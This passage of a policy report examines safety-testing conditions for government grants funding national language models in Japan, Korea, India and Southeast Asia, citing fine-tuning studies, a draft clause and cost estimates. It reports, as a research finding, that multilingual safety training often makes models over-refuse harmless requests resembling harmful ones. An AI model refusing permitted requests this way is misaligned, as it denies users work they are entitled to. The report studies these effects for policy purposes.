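The Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has gone further with direct testing than the published record shows for the other three. It had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, but press accounts describe published results only for Kakao's Kanana. The public and companies that want to use the finalists' models therefore cannot tell whether those models were among the 42.

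The institute could learn a great deal about derivative models from its collection if it has tested both a base model and a model built on it. The competition gives it little reason to test such pairs, because the ministry excludes models that start from foreign weights. But a hospital or bank that fine-tunes K-EXAONE will create a derivative, and the institute's result for the original won't automatically apply to it.

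The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees both the institute and the competition. It could ask the institute to test each remaining model before the next evaluation and give the results to the reviewers. This would link the fourth route in the table above to the second.

### The ASEAN guide and joint tests

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a regional guide on generative AI, which expands an earlier guide on AI governance and ethics. It is also voluntary. ASEAN doesn't fund Sahabat-AI or ThaiLLM and has no testers, so the guide can bind a developer only if a national sponsor or customer adopts it. It is unknown whether any sponsor has adopted it, or whether any developer has used it to compare a derivative model with its base model. AI Singapore's published safety scores come from its own SEA-HELM tests and can't show that SEA-LION follows the guide.

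The institutes also test models together. The international network published reports on its second and third joint exercises in 2025. The second covered testing in different languages. AISI Japan describes the exercises as a way to share methods and findings, and names no Japanese, Indian, Singaporean or Korean national model among those tested. The exercises are therefore not evidence that any institute has special access to the models its government funds.

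A safety institute can run basic tests on many national models without special access, because models such as Swallow, SEA-LION, Sarvam 105B and K-EXAONE can be downloaded. It can't download pre-release versions, the training data, or the results of tests that the developer chose not to publish. The developer would have to hand these over, and the funder is best able to require that.

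## Arguments for and against safety conditions in grants

The case for a safety condition in grants for national language models rests on four claims:

- Further training can change how safely a model behaves, so the base developer's tests do not settle the matter.
- Nobody else reliably tests the adapted model.
- A funder can require a test at modest cost.
- The requirement would change what grantees do, and not merely what they file.

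There is good experimental evidence for the claim about further training, but most of the experiments use small models and short fine-tuning. National teams often do long continued pre-training instead. The claim about grantees' conduct has the least evidence, and much depends on how the funder words the clause.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

The early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that common, harmless data sets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. Both models are now old, so newer experiments matter more.

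In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer assistants on harmless examples from up to five fields. They measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The first column of figures gives the percentage refused before fine-tuning, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
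|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than before. Training on code hardly changed Qwen's refusals but removed most of the smaller Llama's, so a funder can't infer how much refusal a model has lost from the subject of its training data. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

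The seven tests also gave conflicting results. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another. A grantee allowed to choose its own test could truthfully report either number.

General tests can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages would fit a test of just 24 prompts, and the model had already done badly on them before fine-tuning, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably show its size.

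Language is another source of variation. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on one language at a time. Including repeats, variations and the six originals, they examined 357 models. They tested the models with 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language, after native speakers had checked the translations.

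After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, it generally became stricter after training in another language. A team that tested only in English would have concluded the model had become safer.

Some models refused more requests after training. Qwen3 0.6B complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests before training and 36.5% after training in Hindi. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may have deteriorated rather than become safer. Changes in general ability did not reliably indicate changes in safety, so the ability benchmarks funders already favour cannot replace a safety test.

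Hawkins and colleagues chose training settings that change a model quite strongly. When they repeated part of the experiment with gentler settings, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English still rose from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%, depending on the training language.

Safety losses can add up when one team builds on another's derivative. *SafeAnchor* (2026) follows the old Llama 2 7B Chat through successive rounds of training in medicine, law, code, finance and science. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first round and to 24.9 after the fifth. In a chain such as the one from Gemma through SEA-LION to Sahabat-AI, each team might find only a moderate loss relative to the version it had downloaded, so it would need to compare its model with the original as well.

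The damage isn't inevitable. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models whose developers built safety into pre-training instead of leaving it to fine-tuning. Further training on mathematics problems made these models only slightly easier to attack, but it had a much larger effect on models that had learned safety only during fine-tuning. This was a fairly mild test, because mathematics did the least damage in Seth and colleagues' comparison. If developers of base models widely adopt the method and it also works under more damaging training, the case for testing every derivative will weaken.

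### Continued pre-training in another language

Most national teams adapt their base models using far more text than these experiments used. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) came closer to this practice in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They continued the pre-training of OLMo 2, an open assistant model, on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo.

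When training could change every weight, performance on English tasks fell by an average of 20.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 22.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's score for following exact instructions dropped from 67.5% to 45.6%. Freezing the half of the weights that mattered most for English cut the average losses to 3.4% and 2.8%, and preserved the models' safety in English better than the other methods compared.

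A national team can therefore avoid much of the damage if it knows to look for it. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tested safety only in English, so their results don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests in Nepali. The Swallow team used about a thousand times as much new text and mixed in some English, so its losses could be larger or smaller.

*BYOL* (2026), another project that adapts models to new languages, uses a different precaution: merging the original and adapted models. Its developers find that this helps preserve behaviour learned in English, but they don't expect merging alone to make a model safe in several languages.

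For models that people use, the evidence is suggestive but less clear. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on about 2,000 risky prompts in formal Indonesian, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the prompts, while Sahabat-AI, which is built on Gemma 2, gave unsafe answers to 19.3%. On a smaller set of prompts in Sundanese, Sahabat-AI's rate was 34.8%.

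The two assistants also went through different fine-tuning, so this was not a controlled experiment. SEA-LION's rate of 13.3% is even harder to interpret, because Azmi and colleagues label the model inconsistently, once with the size of the Gemma-based version and once with the file name of the Llama-based one. If they tested the Llama version, SEA-LION was much safer than Meta's assistant, which gave unsafe answers to 24.4% of the prompts. If they tested the Gemma version, it was less safe than Google's. A funder needs the exact name of the base model to know whether further training helped or hurt.

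### Whether a small model can do much harm

An opponent could accept all this and still argue that an 8-billion-parameter model for Indonesian or Hindi adds little danger however it behaves. For the worst harms, that is largely right. A small model holds less knowledge than a leading one, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can already find one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) samples public derivatives, including some that developers trained on harmful data and others whose refusals they deliberately removed. Restoring a few refusals in a national model would therefore do little to hinder a determined criminal.

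Most users of a national model aren't criminals, though. A biased or reckless answer can hurt someone applying for a loan or asking a city chatbot about a nursery place, even if the model contains no information about weapons. Hawkins and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to small models because fine-tuning changed them more drastically than it changed larger ones. A larger change isn't necessarily more harmful, but small models also run on phones and laptops, where the developer can't easily watch for misuse or add a filter later.

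A sensible condition would therefore vary with the model. A team building a small assistant could test for bad advice, discrimination and leaks of personal data, and the funder could require only the teams building its few largest models to test for help with weapons.

### Who else would test the model

Base developers test their own models, but the national safety institutes have published tests of few adapted models. *Safety Direction Adapter* points out that organisations can download fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety work. Only some of the model cards on those sites include safety notes. Seth and colleagues think the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage to the model's safety.

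University researchers already test some adapted models. Azmi and colleagues tested Sahabat-AI although no grant condition required it. But they tested it after release, and researchers might never test a model for a smaller language. Some grantees also test their own models, as LG did in South Korea. Such testing does not happen reliably, but where it has been done, a funder could accept the results instead of paying for new tests.

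Critics could reasonably say that a law would be fairer, because it would also bind companies that take no public money. A clause in a GENIAC grant does not apply to a rival model built with private funds. The European Union has such a law, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover companies that modify somebody else's model.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Commission's general threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary model. The duties cover only the company's own changes.

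Few national models of the kind described here would reach that threshold. Swallow's continued pre-training used about 1.3% as many tokens as Meta's pre-training. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 10²² operations, which is also below the fallback threshold. The models that Hawkins and colleagues changed with 1,000 examples would be several orders of magnitude further below it.

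The threshold spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies from legal duties, which is a good reason to have one. But the amount of computation a developer used doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. Even above the threshold, most providers' duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. The act requires adversarial testing only for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. South Korea's compute threshold is higher still.

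A grant condition can cover models that safety laws leave out. It is also arguably fair, because the grantee gets public money in return. If the condition proves useful, the government can draw on that experience when deciding whether to extend the requirement to all developers.

### Weak tests in national languages

Safety training done in English may not carry over to the national language, which is a reason to test models separately in that language. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 Indic languages and found that safety training did not carry over reliably. Some developers might doubt that a separate test is worth the trouble, since the Japanese project's safety group wrote in *LLM-jp* (2024) that English safety training largely suppressed obviously harmful answers in Japanese too. That may still be true of obvious cases, but it is less safe to assume for languages with less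 text or for harms that depend on local customs.

A more serious objection is that tests in these languages may be too poor to justify a condition. Translation alone doesn't solve the problem because, according to *SEA-Guard*, machine translation does badly in many Southeast Asian languages and tends to leave out culturally sensitive subjects. Even Hawkins and colleagues, who had people check their data, found that 17% of a sample of their Irish training examples were inaccurate.

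Safety scores can mislead funders. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found very high refusal rates in Hausa for every version of the model it tested, including the one with no extra training. That version seemed safe only because it couldn't write fluent Hausa, so a funder that looked at the refusal rate alone would have passed a model that was useless in Hausa.

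Repeated tests of the same model can also give different results. Fraser and colleagues compared 150 versions of two models fine-tuned on two data sets. Safety scores varied, often substantially, with the random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of training) and with how much randomness the tester allowed in the model's answers.

These are strong arguments against a strict pass mark but weaker ones against testing at all. A team can reduce each problem by repeating the test and reporting the spread of results, having native speakers write the questions, and checking whether the answers make sense. A test with known flaws would still have revealed the fourfold rise in Portuguese.

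### A draft clause and its cost

The following clause is an invention, for a grant that pays for a chatbot or a general language model:

> The grantee shall complete the following work before publishing the model or receiving the final payment, whichever comes first. It shall name each existing model that it built on or used to write training data, with its version and licence. It shall put the same requests in the national language to the finished model and to the original developer's assistant, at least three times each, including harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and questions about lawful political subjects. It shall have native speakers who did not train the model judge the answers, and have outside testers try to make the model misbehave. It shall publish the method and results with the model, and explain what it did about any result worse than the original's.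 If the model was trained from random weights, the grantee shall compare it with an open model of similar size. The funder shall treat the reasonable cost of this work as eligible.

The comparison is with the original developer's assistant because refusals from a model that has only been pre-trained mean little. If the developer published no assistant, the funder and grantee would have to agree on another model. The grantee could hold back details that would help an attacker.

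The budget for such a clause can be small compared with a GENIAC grant. The average grant for 2026 is about 625 million yen if NEDO spends all the money it set aside, and 1% of that is about 6 million yen. The estimate below assumes that 500 requests are run three times on each of two models, which produces 3,000 answers.

| Work | Assumption | Yen |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check 500 requests | 20 minutes each, at 5,000 yen an hour | 830,000 |
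| Run both models | One day on a server with eight H100 chips | 50,000 |
| Judge 3,000 answers | Two readers, two minutes per answer, same hourly rate | 1,000,000 |
| Red-team the finished model | Two outside testers, ten days each at 80,000 yen a day | 1,600,000 |
| Repeat the test after repairs | 1,500 answers and another day of computing | 550,000 |
| Write the report | Five days at 60,000 yen a day | 300,000 |
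| Total | | 4,330,000 |

This estimate is illustrative. Only the computing cost is based on a published price: the lowest bid in India's programme for such a server, 1,224 rupees an hour, converted at an assumed 1.7 yen to the rupee. The wages and working times are assumptions, and a specialist firm might charge several times as much for red-teaming. Even if the total doubled, the work would cost about 1.4% of the average grant.

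Averages understate the burden on small teams. Tech Mahindra's support of 1.06 crore rupees is worth roughly 18 million yen at the same exchange rate, and the full exercise at Japanese wages would take up about a quarter of it. Lower Indian wages would reduce that share, but a funder could reduce it more by supplying a common set of questions and paying one group of testers to examine several models. The smallest grantees would then only have to run the questions and respond to the results.

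The draft clause would also let large Japanese firms claim for human testers, because it would make the cost of the work eligible. NEDO already lets applicants budget for lectures and exhibitions that explain their research to the public, so it accepts some costs that don't go directly into training the model.

A developer might turn down public money to avoid the condition. The cost of the test alone seems unlikely to deter developers, since it is about 1% of the grant and NEDO pays half or two thirds of eligible costs. South Korea attracted 15 consortia even though it required them to train a model from scratch, which costs far more than the test. Bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent, since the clause would make a company publish a result that its unfunded rivals could keep secret. A funder could reduce this concern by giving the grantee a few weeks to fix the model before publication,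 as long as the report also includes the first result.

### Whether the condition would change conduct

A test changes a model only if the team acts on the result, and fixing a model can take fairly little training. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model that had the highest rate of unsafe answers in their comparison, once on 2,014 examples of risky prompts with safe answers. On 500 prompts in formal Indonesian, unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35. In Javanese they fell from 196 to 45, although all the training examples were in formal Indonesian. The model's scores on six Indonesian ability tests changed by less than one point.

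The prompts were straightforward, so these results don't show that Sailor2 would withstand a clever attacker. Azmi and colleagues also didn't check whether it had begun to refuse reasonable requests. Safety training can cause this, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which applied such training in many languages to several open models. The training made the models safer, even in languages it didn't include, but often made them refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The increase was slight for Apertus, the Swiss model behind one version of SEA-LION, and substantial for Olmo. A further round of training removed the problem for Apertus but only part of it for some other models.

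A condition that rewarded refusals alone would push teams towards this fault. The draft clause includes harmless requests for that reason.

Teams might also repair only what the test measures. In Seth and colleagues' lending example, the repaired model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, up from 91.5% before the original fine-tuning. But protected traits still appeared in 83.3% of its answers to the lending prompts, up from 66.7% before that fine-tuning. A team that reported only the general score could have claimed that its assistant had become safer. Outside testers who know how the model will be used are more likely to notice problems that the standard questions don't cover.

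Older conditions on research grants show that funders can administer this kind of rule. Under a US policy issued in 2014, institutions that took federal money for the life sciences had to review experiments with 15 dangerous agents and toxins for seven kinds of effect, such as making a disease easier to transmit. If a project raised concern, the institution had to draw up a plan to reduce the risk, and the government could suspend or end funding if the institution didn't comply. The policy also covered such experiments at those institutions when someone else paid for them. A funder of language models could likewise require its test for every model a grantee publishes during the grant, whoever paid for it, which would answer part of the complaint about unfunded models.

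The narrow list made the US duty manageable, but it could miss dangerous work with unlisted agents. Rules that a government can add to its grants quickly can also be removed quickly. The US government later adopted a broader policy, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that one too.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, spreads its ethics review over the life of a project. Applicants fill in a self-assessment, which includes questions about AI, and ethics experts screen the proposals that are in line for funding. The experts' requirements can become duties under the grant agreement. This case-by-case review suits varied models better than a fixed list of conditions would, but it takes time and qualified reviewers, so it is harder to fit into a six-month GENIAC project.

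Both precedents show that a funder can make a risk review an enforceable term, but not that the reviews made research safer. The best evidence would come from comparing similar grantees with and without a testing clause. A funder could make this comparison fairly easily by introducing the clause for some projects a year before the others and then testing all the models itself.

Enforcement would matter as much as wording. NEDO requires grant recipients to prevent technology leaks and can cancel their funding if they fail to, which shows that it can check and enforce detailed terms when it wants to. If an application contains false information, NEDO can also cancel the award back to the start of the project and demand repayment with a surcharge. A similar penalty for inventing test results would deter fraud. It would be less effective against a team that honestly runs an easy test, so the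 funder would have to approve the test questions before training ends.

### Political control in the name of safety

If a ministry can define which answers are unsafe, it could include criticism of the government. The risk is greater for a national model than for a private one, because the state pays for it and may also use the model to answer citizens.

The test by Azmi and colleagues shows how political judgements can enter a safety measure without an order from a ministry. One of its 19 types of harm is advocacy of regional separatism, and the researchers write that a model should by convention refuse to engage in it. A model that urges violence against a neighbouring ethnic group is plainly dangerous, but a peaceful case for regional independence is an ordinary political argument in many countries, and a student in Papua might have good reasons to ask for one. The researchers chose a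 better standard for disputed events in Indonesia's history, where they expect the model to explain that several interpretations exist.

A funder can limit the danger by listing the harms in its public call, so that officials can't add new ones after seeing a model's answers. Under the draft clause, a grantee would have to report a model that answered harmful requests, but also one that refused political questions, such as those about an election or a corruption case. People outside the ministry should write the political questions.

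None of this would stop a government determined to censor, because it could use ordinary law or privately instruct the grantee, whether or not the grant contained a safety clause. But if the grantee must publish the results for political questions too, outsiders might at least notice if the model stops answering those questions.
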